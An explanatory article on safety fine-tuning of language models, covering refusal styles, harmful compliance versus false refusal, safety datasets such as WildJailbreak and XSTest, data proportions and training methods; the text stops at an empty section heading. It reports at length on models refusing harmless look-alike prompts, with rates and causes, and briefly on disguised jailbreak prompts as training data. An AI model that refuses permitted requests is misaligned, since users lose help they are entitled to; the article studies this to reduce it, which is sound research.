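# Safety fine-tuning with refusals, explained refusals and safe alternatives

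## What safety fine-tuning is and the kinds of safe response

Safety supervised fine-tuning, or safety SFT, trains a language model to handle harmful requests by giving it examples to imitate. Developers collect harmful prompts, pair each one with a safe response, mix the pairs with ordinary instruction data, and train the model to reproduce the responses. A safe response may be a one-sentence refusal, an explanation of why the request is harmful, or a suggestion of something safe. Which kind developers choose affects how the trained model responds to prompts that were not in its training data, including harmless ones.

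Training starts from a base model, a neural network that only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer, a list of similar questions, or the rest of an imaginary forum thread. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, points out that a base model also reproduces the patterns of its training data indiscriminately, including misinformation and toxicity.

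Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns this text-continuer into something that answers. Developers train the base model further on pairs of prompts and responses, still by next-token prediction, and the model picks up the habit of responding to a request in the way the examples do. The training procedure adjusts the model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, define the loss for safety SFT as an average over all the training pairs. Each pair contributes

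$$\ell(x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ is the target response of $n$ tokens, and $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable weights. The probability that the model assigns to the target token at position $t$, given the prompt and the preceding response tokens, is $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$. The loss for one example, $\ell(x, y)$, is minus the sum of the log probabilities of the target tokens. The training set, over which the loss is averaged, combines general instruction data with harmful prompts and their safe responses.

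Suppose a target response opens with the tokens "I", "'m" and "sorry", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, they add 1.61, 0.11 and 0.11 to the loss, a total of about 1.82. Most of this comes from the first token, because the model put most of the probability on other openings, perhaps "Sure". If training raises the probability of "I" to 0.8, the total for the three tokens drops to about 0.43.

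The formula treats general and safety examples alike. It doesn't mark any prompt as harmful or include a rule about burglary. The training data contains many prompts followed by answers and a smaller number followed by refusals, and training finds weights that separate the two groups by whatever features distinguish them. These may not be the features a person would use.

A model trained only to follow instructions also follows harmful ones, because almost every request in general instruction data is followed by a cooperative answer, so cooperating lowers the loss. A request for a burglary guide has the same form as a request for a bread recipe, and pretraining gives the base model enough knowledge to continue either. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) read 50 responses to malicious instructions from a model trained without safety examples and judged 44 of them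 unsafe.

Removing the safety data from a modern training mix gives a cleaner test. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for turning base models into assistants, did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The model's average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed about the same. The score may have stayed as high as 74.7 partly because general data often includes refusals by accident. Bianchi and colleagues note that models trained on collections of ChatGPT conversations inherit some of ChatGPT's guardrails.

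In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on three Qwen3 base models, using about 10,000 examples that were either all general or half general and half safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training responses, 37.3% of harmful requests succeeded on the smallest model after general data alone, and 17.2% after the balanced mix. On the largest model, the rates were 20.4% and 10.5%. The gap was smaller when each base model wrote its own training responses, and it disappeared on the largest model (11.6% after general data alone and 12.6% after the mix). Safety examples usually help, then, but how much depends on the model and on who wrote the rest of the data.

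### Where safety SFT sits in training

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient illustration because its developers released the data and the intermediate models from every stage. As Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe it, the order runs as follows:

- Pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text.
- Midtraining on another 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, followed by a shorter stage that extends the length of text the model can handle. The result is the base model.
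- SFT on prompts with written responses. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, about 90,000 of 2.27 million examples, or 4%, came from safety datasets.
- Preference learning by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better.
- Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

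The last two stages supply information about how responses compare, which SFT lacks because each example contains only one response to copy. DPO raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model trained on human rankings scores responses. Olmo 3 uses a variant called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as replacing the reward model with a fixed rule-based check. Safety data can also be used after SFT, and Olmo 3's preference data includes roughly 12,000 safety prompts.

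Most of the measured change in safety nevertheless seems to occur during SFT. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the released 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. A judge model labelled 39.0% of the base model's answers unsafe. For the Instruct version, which answers without a reasoning trace, the rate was 3.0% after SFT, rose after DPO and ended at 3.9% after reinforcement learning. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate was 35.4% for the base model, 4.8% after SFT and 9.8% after reinforcement learning.

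The base model's remaining 61% are mostly not meaningful refusals, since a base model that rambles off topic also produces nothing unsafe. The SFT stage added millions of general examples along with the safety ones, so the drop can't be attributed to the safety examples alone. The Tulu 3 removal experiment is better evidence of their effect.

Developers can also introduce safety data before SFT. Zhao and colleagues did so in a mid-training stage, using documents and worked reasoning about both safe and harmful prompts. They computed the loss on the prompt tokens as well as the response, as in pretraining. For the middle-sized Qwen3 model, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 34.1% to 6.6% before any SFT. This option is fairly new, and developers still usually teach a model how to word a refusal during safety SFT.

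### One prompt, five safe responses

The prompt "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house" comes from the training set of Bianchi and colleagues. The table below divides five safe responses to it into their parts. Each row, read from left to right, is one complete response.

| Response type | Refusal statement | Rationale | Safe help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. | none | none |
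| Explained refusal | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. | Breaking into a house is a crime, and it can end with someone badly hurt. | none |
| Rationale-only response | none | Breaking into a house is a crime, and it can end with someone badly hurt. | none |
| Redirection | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. | none | If you're locked out of your own home, a locksmith can let you in. |
| Partial answer | none | none | Burglars commonly get in through unlocked doors and ground-floor windows. Good door locks, window locks and a light at the back make a home harder to enter. |

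*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) splits safety responses into a refusal statement, which is the sentence that declines, and a rationale, which explains why the request is harmful. The explained refusal and the rationale-only response in the table differ only in the refusal statement, so experimenters can compare them to find out what that sentence does.

The rationale-only response still withholds the guide, but it implies the refusal instead of stating it. A direct refusal consists of the refusal statement and little or nothing more.

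Redirection means pointing the user to a safe alternative, with or without a refusal statement. Here the writer guesses at an innocent need behind the request (someone has lost their keys) and offers help with that. The partial answer stays closer to the subject, giving the safe portion of what the user asked in general terms and leaving out the steps. It is useful to an owner who wants to secure a home. In principle, a burglar could use it too, but would get only what any home-security leaflet would say. The partial answer's safety depends more than that of the other four kinds of response on where the writer draws the line between general and specific.

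An educational refusal is an explained refusal written to teach the user about the risk or principle involved, often with a better course suggested. *EduGuardBench* (2025), which tests models in the role of teachers, ranks it as the top grade of refusal. The explained refusal above would become educational if it added a sentence on what a break-in does to the people who live there and another on lawful ways to test one's own locks.

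Actual responses rarely fit just one row of the table. In three sentences, the reply that Bianchi and colleagues paired with the burglary prompt apologizes and declines (a refusal statement), says that people should follow the law (a rationale), and offers help with something legal (the start of a redirection).

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models to measure how common such mixtures are. The models did not comply in about 77% of responses. Of those refusals, 70% gave an ethical or legal reason, 23% gave no reason, and a few cited company policy or a lack of ability. In 55% of refusals the model offered to help with something else, and in 39% it supplied a safe alternative. Models differed widely. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92%.

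Authors also name these types differently, and a few of the differences affect the numbers. Kim and Kim call a direct refusal "Statement-Only". EduGuardBench's "standard refusal" is similar, but it may include a generic reason, such as that the model is an AI. Li and colleagues distinguish between only offering an alternative and actually providing one, while the term "redirection" covers both.

"Partial compliance" is the label most likely to mislead, because studies define it differently. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), who tested five response strategies on users in *Let Them Down Easy!*, use it for general information without usable detail and count it as a form of refusal. Li and colleagues use it for responses that deliver a recognizable part of what was requested, and count it separately from refusals. The same response could therefore raise the refusal rate in one study and lower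 it in another.

### Two ways to be wrong

A safety-trained model can fail by answering a harmful prompt, which is called harmful compliance, or by refusing a harmless one, which is called false refusal. The rate of harmful compliance is the share of harmful prompts the model answers, and the rate of false refusal is the share of harmless prompts it refuses. Researchers usually measure false refusal on harmless look-alikes, which are safe prompts worded like harmful ones, such as "How do I kill weeds?"

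Suppose a test contains 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless prompts that resemble them. If a model answers 4 of the harmful prompts and refuses 30 of the harmless ones, its harmful compliance rate is 4% and its false refusal rate is 30%.

Both rates are needed to show whether a model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. A program that refuses every prompt has a harmful compliance rate of 0%, lower than the model's 4%, but a false refusal rate of 100%. A program that answers everything has the reverse. In general, a system that ignores the prompt and refuses a fraction $p$ of the time has an expected harmful compliance rate of $1-p$ and an expected false refusal rate of $p$, which add up to 100%. For example, refusing nine prompts in ten at random gives rates of about 10% and 90%. The rates of the model in the example add up to only 34%, so it must be distinguishing harmful prompts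 from harmless ones to some extent.

Real training runs show the same problem. Lu and colleagues tracked three models through safety SFT and found that refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless look-alikes rose together. By the end, two of the models refused more than 90% of the harmful prompts, but refusals of the look-alikes had passed 20%. Zhao and colleagues used only harmful prompts in one mid-training run. Compliance with harmful prompts fell to zero, but false refusals rose sharply and general usefulness dropped.

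Two models can also answer harmful prompts at the same rate but harmless ones at very different rates. Kim and Kim trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on explained refusals and another on rationale-only responses. Both copies answered 2% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a standard test set. On XSTest's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the copy trained on explained refusals answered 39% and the other answered 71%.

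Both rates are hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used. The copy trained on explained refusals answered 2% of the prompts in AdvBench but 25% of those in HarmBench, a harder collection. To measure false refusals, test designers choose harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones because models are likely to refuse them, so a 30% false refusal rate on these prompts does not mean that a model refuses 30% of ordinary users' requests.

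Results also depend on how responses are counted. One simple method looks for stock openings such as "I am sorry". In the table above, it would catch the direct refusal, the explained refusal and the redirection, but would count the rationale-only response and the partial answer as harmful compliance. Most recent studies instead use a judge model, a second language model that reads and labels each response. A judge can recognize a refusal that contains no refusal statement, but it still needs instructions on how to label partial answers, and different judges apply different standards. Latif and colleagues, who used several judges, warn that absolute rates from different judges are not interchangeable.

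## Choosing the prompts and their proportions

A developer building a safety SFT dataset has to decide which harmful and harmless prompts to include, and how many of each. The standard loss treats every example alike, so these choices largely determine where the trained model starts to refuse. Early studies mostly varied the number of harmful prompts. More recent studies focus equally on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and some also change each example's weight in training.

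### Finding harmful prompts

Developers usually start from a list of harm categories, such as hate speech, dangerous physical advice and help with crimes, and use it to check that the dataset has no large gaps. There is no standard list. AIR-Bench, a test set of 5,694 prompts that *ReasoningShield* (2025) describes, follows real regulations and policies, while other lists come from researchers' own taxonomies. Leaving prompts unlabelled makes it harder to find out later which kinds a model handles badly. Bianchi and colleagues did not record, for instance, which group a hateful prompt targets, and note that they therefore don't know whether their models are more harmful on some kinds of instruction than on others.

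Prompts often come from red-team transcripts, in which people try to draw harmful answers out of a model. Anthropic released a large collection of these in 2022, as well as HH-RLHF, a set of conversations for training models to be helpful and harmless. Later datasets often reuse the prompts but discard the responses, which Bianchi and colleagues found too generic to serve as good refusals. BeaverTails is larger, with safety labels on more than 330,000 question-answer pairs and over 360,000 expert comparisons between answers. A related collection, PKU-SafeRLHF, also supplies harmless prompts.

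Models can also write harmful prompts or rewrite existing ones. The best-known rewritten set is WildJailbreak, from 2024. Its developers took jailbreak tactics (ways of disguising a request so that a model will answer it) from real conversations and applied them to direct harmful requests. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that 82,728 disguised harmful prompts remained after the developers filtered out low-risk and off-topic ones. A sample of 2,000 of these prompts averages 142 tokens, compared with 18 for the direct requests in HarmBench.

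Models seem to need disguised prompts in their training data to learn to refuse disguised requests. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced WildJailbreak, includes a model trained only on the direct prompts. It did best of all the versions on direct harmful requests but improved only slightly against disguised ones.

WildGuardMix, from the same developers, has a training set of 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are standalone prompts and 37,976 are prompts with responses (*WildGuard*, 2024). Models wrote some of the prompts, both direct and disguised. Others come from real users and from earlier datasets that human annotators wrote. The developers intended WildGuardMix for training moderation tools, which classify text as harmful or harmless, but it has also become a standard source of SFT prompts.

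### Removing duplicates and test items

The loss is an average over examples, so a prompt that appears ten times counts ten times. Repeats therefore shift the balance of the dataset without adding coverage. Training prompts that also appear in the test set cause a different problem, since the model may refuse them because it has seen them before.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues look for shared runs of eight tokens, called 8-grams, and drop training data that matches at least half of the 8-grams in a test item. A test prompt of 12 tokens contains five 8-grams, so they would drop a training prompt that shares three of them. The rule ignores stock phrases that carry no information about the task. For safety data, however, it can miss paraphrases that make the same request without sharing an 8-gram. Many test prompts are also very short. The 50 harmless look-alikes that Bianchi and colleagues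 used average 7.9 words, which leaves room for one or two 8-grams at most.

Exact matching also can't reveal that two datasets share a source. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak both draw on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, so training on the first may inflate a system's score on the second. To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers tested their harm detector on 412 WildJailbreak prompts that share little wording with WildGuardMix and use attack strategies absent from it. The detector's score dropped only modestly. Nobody seems to have published the same check for a model's refusals.

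### Covering other languages

Most of these prompts are in English. Translating them is harder than it sounds, because a well-aligned model asked to translate a harmful prompt often refuses. Translation also leaves English-speaking people and institutions in the text. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, get around both problems with templates:

1. A model finds the words that make a prompt harmful and replaces them with labelled slots.
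2. A judge model checks that the template still makes sense.
3. The first model translates the text around the slots, and the judge checks the translation. Each template also gets two paraphrases.
4. The first model fills the slots in the target language, and the judge checks the finished prompts.

In the invented template "How can I get ILLICIT SUBSTANCE through airport security?", filling the slot with "heroin" makes a harmful prompt, and filling it with "baby formula" makes a harmless one. For languages other than English, a third kind of fill uses local organizations, events and groups.

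Each seed prompt has three templates per language and up to five harmful fills per template, so across 44 languages one English seed can produce up to 660 harmful prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues started with 2,500 harmful prompts from WildGuardMix and ended with about 1.8 million prompts of all kinds. Because the variants of a seed are near-copies, the team split the data by seed, using all prompts derived from 2,000 seeds for training and those from the other 500 for testing.

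English results are a poor guide to results in other languages. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct answered none of HarmBench's 200 English prompts but 13.7% of the translated versions. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct showed the opposite pattern, answering 13.0% in English and 5.3% in translation.

Safety SFT on the new data, followed by DPO, gave mixed results. The table shows rates on the multilingual HarmBench prompts and their harmless counterparts for three models that had already received instruction and safety training.

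| Model | Stage | Harmful compliance | False refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | before | 21.5% | 2.7% |
| | after SFT | 4.3% | 28.4% |
| | after SFT and DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | before | 15.9% | 4.5% |
| | after SFT | 1.7% | 14.1% |
| | after SFT and DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | before | 2.3% | 23.2% |
| | after SFT | 3.0% | 13.5% |
| | after SFT and DPO | 1.3% | 6.0% |

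False refusals rose sharply for the two models that had started with few, even though the SFT data included harmless counterparts to the harmful prompts, with helpful answers. Llama also lost 16 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. But harmful compliance fell almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those it included.

Some of the false refusals may be reasonable. Safety experts who spoke the languages reviewed a sample and agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. When they disagreed with a harmless label, it was often because the softened version still read as harmful. The before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the templates from the effect of adding more safety data.

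### Adding harmless prompts

The harmless part of the dataset consists mostly of ordinary instructions, which keep the model answering by default. The rest is harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Researchers often take the ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with responses that an OpenAI model wrote in 2023.

Ordinary instructions do little to mark the boundary of harm, because a request for a bread recipe has almost nothing in common with a request for a poison recipe. Look-alikes are there to supply that boundary. XSTest, whose prompts serve for both testing and training, includes several kinds:

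- words with two meanings ("shoot a photo")
- figures of speech ("kill time")
- violent verbs with harmless targets ("kill weeds in my garden")
- questions about discrimination that make no sense, such as why gay people can't time travel

*aiXamine* (2025) describes two more kinds of harmless prompts in WildGuardMix's test set. Some discuss sensitive but legitimate subjects, such as the history of slavery. Others are innocent requests written like jailbreaks, with role-play or a fictional frame. The second kind matters if the training data contains disguised harmful prompts, because without it the model could learn to refuse anything that involves role-play. WildJailbreak has 78,710 of these disguised harmless prompts, almost one for each disguised harmful one. Some later work matches harmless examples to the particular phrases that trigger refusals.

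CoCoNot, which Brahman and colleagues released in 2024, covers "contextual noncompliance", meaning requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out, whether because of harm or for other reasons. It also has a contrasting set of 379 prompts that seem to call for refusal but don't. People wrote the first examples, GPT-4 produced more, and both people and models checked them.

The proportions vary a good deal. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a parameter, $\lambda$, to set the share of harmful prompts in its reinforcement learning data. With 2,000 prompts and $\lambda = 0.3$, 600 are harmful and 1,400 are harmless. Half of the harmless ones are ordinary and half resemble harmful prompts. SFT data could be balanced the same way, but most SFT recipes just give counts.

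### The Safety-Tuned LLaMAs experiment

In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues made the first careful measurement of how much safety data SFT needs. They drew 2,000 questions at random from Anthropic's red-team collection and had GPT-3.5-turbo turn each into an instruction, so that "How do I poison food?" would become "Describe methods to poison food." The same model wrote the safe responses, most of them refusals, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

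They then added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca examples and trained a separate model on each mixture. Results were similar for LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B. The table gives the mixtures as percentages, along with LLaMA 7B's scores on three question-answering benchmarks and on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model.

| Safety examples | Share of training set | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | AlpacaEval wins |
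|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.2 | 34.8 | 79.7 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 76.9 | 34.2 | 79.7 | 31.2% |
| 300 | 1.5% | 77.2 | 34.6 | 79.7 | 31.8% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 77.1 | 34.8 | 79.5 | 34.2% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 77.2 | 35.2 | 79.3 | 30.8% |
| 1,500 | 7.0% | 77.3 | 34.6 | 79.8 | 33.5% |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 77.1 | 34.6 | 79.3 | 33.0% |

Adding safety examples reduced harmfulness but did not move any of the benchmark scores in a consistent direction. The researchers measured harmfulness by scoring responses to several sets of harmful prompts with a model they had trained on human ratings of red-team conversations. Harmfulness scores started to drop with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large reduction. OpenAI's moderation tool showed the same pattern.

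The benchmarks did not detect overcaution on safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. On 50 such prompts from an early version of XSTest, the model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded overcautiously to more than half. With so small a sample, a result of 50% would be consistent with a true rate from about 36% to 64%, but even 36% would be a serious problem. Two of the authors also compared responses to these prompts without knowing which model had written them, and they often preferred those from the model with no safety training.

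Whether the training prompts were questions or instructions also mattered. One set of models trained on the original red-team questions, another on the same requests rewritten as instructions, and a third on an even mixture. The models trained only on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than the other two sets. So training a model to refuse "How do I break into a house?" only partly teaches it to refuse "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." Similarly, in testing, even models trained without safety data usually disagreed with a hateful claim when asked whether they agreed with it, but they would write an argument for the claim when told to.

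The study used no more than 2,000 safety examples and models no larger than 13 billion parameters, and it tested only direct requests, not jailbreaks. The safety data contained no harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so the experiment can't show whether the overcaution comes from the amount of safety data or from the lack of these counterexamples.

### How much safety data later work uses

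Lu and colleagues repeated this recipe on newer models, using 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful prompts (4.8% of the total), in the runs where they saw both kinds of refusal rise together. The 2023 findings about dose seem to hold roughly for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. But Qwen2.5-1.5B gave safe responses to only 72% of harmful prompts, so a dose that is enough for one model may be too small for another.

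*WildTeaming at Scale* likewise found that including 2,000 WildJailbreak examples significantly improved results over a mix with no refusals, and that adding more helped further. Replacing the safety data in an existing mix with WildJailbreak improved HarmBench results by 85.1% in relative terms, so the kind of prompt apparently matters at least as much as the number.

Fewer safety examples can be enough with a different loss. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, paired harmful prompts with harmful responses and trained the model to avoid those responses. At each position in a harmful response, their loss pushes the model's predicted next token away from the harmful one, measuring distance by the tokens' meanings. A simpler loss that only lowers the probability of the harmful response needed more data. With one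 harmful example for every 200 ordinary ones (0.5%), the semantic loss made responses to four sets of harmful prompts nearly safe. They contrast this with the 3% that Bianchi and colleagues recommend, which slightly overstates the advantage because Bianchi and colleagues also saw some improvement at 0.5%.

This method trains on no refusals, which makes it a useful test of why false refusals occur. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham conclude that safe responses in the training data are not the cause of overcaution. That seems right if they mean the sole cause, but the wording of the responses still affects how often a model falsely refuses, as Kim and Kim's comparison of explained refusals with rationale-only responses showed.

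Large open recipes use a share close to the one that worked in 2023. The counts below come from Ettinger and colleagues' SFT data for Olmo 3, whose reasoning version is called Think.

| | Instruct | Think 7B | Think 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 10,957 | 10,227 | 9,549 |
| WildGuardMix | 49,373 | 38,315 | 36,673 |
| WildJailbreak | 49,965 | 41,100 | 40,002 |
| All safety prompts | 110,295 | 89,642 | 86,224 |
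| Whole SFT dataset | 2,152,112 | 2,268,468 | 2,253,916 |
| Safety share | 5.1% | 4.0% | 3.8% |

The similarity is partly superficial. All the safety prompts in the 2023 experiment came from red-team questions, whereas all three of Olmo 3's sources include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The share of harmful prompts in Olmo 3 must therefore be below 4% or 5%. Olmo 3 also has roughly 50 times as many safety prompts as the largest 2023 mixture. No published experiment varies the safety share of the full Olmo 3 mix, and there is no particular reason to think 4% is optimal.

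Ettinger and colleagues tested the effect of safety data on other skills. They started with 100,000 general examples and added up to 100,000 from one category at a time. For the Instruct recipe, adding safety data lowered the average score from 29.0 to 27.0, with a coding test falling from 23.2 to 14.0. For the Think recipe, the average rose from 39.2 to 40.9, mostly because of better chat responses. The safety share in these trials was far above the final 4% or 5%, so any drop in coding performance in the finished model is probably much smaller. The reported scores didn't include safety, so the trials couldn't identify the best amount of safety data.

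### Selecting prompts by a model's activations

If only a few harmful prompts fit in the budget, it makes sense to avoid ones that teach the same thing. Category lists may not help much in finding this overlap. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) as it read each one. Prompts from different papers, with very different wording, often produced similar activations.

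Their selection method works on these activations. They compress the activations at the last token of each prompt, taken from a middle layer, to 25 dimensions that keep 73% of the variation. They then choose prompts one at a time, each time taking the one farthest from everything already chosen:

$$i_{t+1} = \arg\max_{i \notin S_t} \; \min_{j \in S_t} \; \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert$$

$S_t$ is the set of prompts chosen so far, and $z_i$ is the compressed activation of prompt $i$. The inner minimum is the distance from a candidate to its nearest chosen prompt. A near-duplicate of a chosen prompt has a distance close to zero, so it is chosen last.

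Kang and colleagues compared this method with random selection by fine-tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on 50 to 100 jailbreak prompts. They always used two harmless prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF for every harmful one, so that only the choice of jailbreaks differed. A third of the prompts were therefore harmful, several times the share in the recipes above, but this model had already learned to follow instructions.

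| Jailbreak prompts | WildJailbreak, selected | WildJailbreak, random | Combined tactics, selected | Combined tactics, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1% | 6.3% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| 80 | 21.9% | 20.1% | 34.5% | 33.0% |
| 100 | 24.9% | 23.1% | 47.0% | 45.3% |

The percentages show how many of 2,000 test prompts the model explicitly refused. Each prompt in the second test set combines two to five jailbreak tactics.

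Selected prompts beat random ones at every budget tested, but always by less than two percentage points. Doubling the number of random prompts from 50 to 100 added 17 points on WildJailbreak and 37 on the other test set. For a developer who can get more prompts, adding them looks much more useful at this scale than selecting them carefully. Selection might matter more when writing a good response to each prompt is expensive. Both test sets contain only attacks, so it's unclear whether selected prompts cause more or fewer false refusals than random ones.

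### Setting a limit for each example

Changing the proportions of a dataset is an imprecise way to control refusals, because the loss only measures the average across prompts. Suppose a developer wants the model to refuse each harmful prompt with a probability of at least 0.9. If the model refuses nine prompts with probability 1 and a tenth with probability 0.1, the average is 0.91, which is above the target, but the model will still answer the tenth prompt most of the time.

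Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, replace the average with a limit for every example. Their training problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x_u) \ge \varepsilon_U \;\text{ and }\; \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x_h) \le \varepsilon_H$$

The first part keeps the outputs of the model $\pi_\theta$ on ordinary instructions close to those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a helpful but unsafe version. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ. The constraints require the probability of a refusal $y_r$ to be at least $\varepsilon_U$ for every unsafe prompt $x_u$ and at most $\varepsilon_H$ for every harmless prompt $x_h$.

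To enforce the constraints, the training procedure gives each example its own weight, which grows while the example violates its limit and shrinks once it satisfies the limit. Prompts that keep violating their limits therefore influence training more and more, while easy ones stop affecting the model. Ordinary SFT, by contrast, keeps pushing up the probability of a refusal even on prompts that the model already refuses reliably. Some limits may be impossible to meet, for example when a prompt is mislabelled, so a relaxed version lets individual examples miss their limits with a penalty.

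Hounie and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with 1,000 long Alpaca examples and 12,000 examples from BeaverTails. Safety data therefore outnumbered general data by 12 to 1, whereas general data is usually the larger share. The model refused 100% of held-out unsafe prompts, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell by 5%. Other methods that reached the same refusal rate, including one that constrained only the average, lost 9%. The improvement was largest on the hardest cases. In the worst 5% of test examples, the average violation was 0.09 with a limit on each example and 0.31 with a limit on the average.

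These are good results, but AlpacaEval consists of ordinary requests, and the harmless limit $\varepsilon_H$ also applies only to ordinary instructions in this experiment. A model that refuses every unsafe prompt could still refuse many harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. A natural next step would be to include these look-alikes among the harmless prompts, with their own limits.

### Separating look-alikes before fine-tuning

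The obvious remedy for false refusals is to add harmless prompts that look harmful, paired with helpful answers, to the SFT data. Lu and colleagues tried this with prompts from XSTest and compared it with contrastive refinement, their name for a separate stage before SFT that uses the same prompts.

Their case for a separate stage starts from how training on one prompt affects another. When the model learns to refuse a harmful prompt $x$, the change in its probability of refusing a different prompt $x'$ is roughly

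$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

where $K(x', x)$ measures how similarly the two prompts' outputs respond to changes in the model's weights. If $K$ is large, an update that makes the model refuse "How do I kill my neighbour?" will also make it refuse "How do I kill a Python process?" Lu and colleagues estimated $K$ for 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary ones. It was high between harmful prompts and look-alikes from the beginning, and SFT hardly changed it. On this account, the confusion comes from pretraining, and SFT merely attaches refusals to it.

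Contrastive refinement tries to reduce $K$ before safety SFT. It uses 250 look-alikes from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts from HH-RLHF. It trains the model so that activations at a middle layer are similar for prompts in the same group and dissimilar for prompts in different groups. Pairs that the model distinguishes poorly are weighted more heavily. The layers after the middle one stay fixed. Safety SFT then proceeds as usual, with 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 different harmful prompts.

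The table shows the share of harmless look-alikes that each model answered on four test sets, and the share of its responses to harmful prompts that a judge model labelled safe. It omits XSTest because two of the three methods trained on its prompts.

| Model | Method | CoCoNot | OR-Bench | OKTest | PHTest | Safe on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SFT | 88% | 72% | 75% | 75% | 72% |
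| | SFT with look-alikes | 90% | 69% | 76% | 75% | 77% |
| | contrastive, then SFT | 98% | 83% | 86% | 86% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 87% | 34% | 87% | 80% | 95% |
| | SFT with look-alikes | 89% | 53% | 85% | 83% | 95% |
| | contrastive, then SFT | 96% | 71% | 94% | 91% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | SFT | 94% | 59% | 89% | 85% | 93% |
| | SFT with look-alikes | 96% | 59% | 87% | 85% | 91% |
| | contrastive, then SFT | 99% | 85% | 92% | 90% | 91% |

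Adding look-alikes to the SFT data did surprisingly little to reduce false refusals. Apart from a 19-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B on OR-Bench, no look-alike result changed by more than three points. The contrastive stage improved all twelve look-alike results and lowered safety scores by at most two points. Both methods drew their look-alikes from the same source, so the difference must come from how training used them.

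Look-alikes may still be useful as ordinary SFT data. XSTest supplies only 250 of them, against 1,000 harmful prompts, and they follow a handful of patterns. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports that its far larger and more varied mixture of harmful and harmless prompts improved safety without exaggerated caution. However, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham found that adding another model's responses to look-alikes damaged their model's language abilities.

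Contrastive refinement has its own drawbacks. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by one or two points, and Llama-3-8B lost six points on OpenBookQA. A judge model preferred the refined models' general responses to those of the plain SFT models about 46% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, though it slightly favoured the refined version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Lu and colleagues also counted answers to look-alikes by filtering out refusal phrases, so a response that avoided the question without declining would count as an answer.

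## Writing and checking the safe responses

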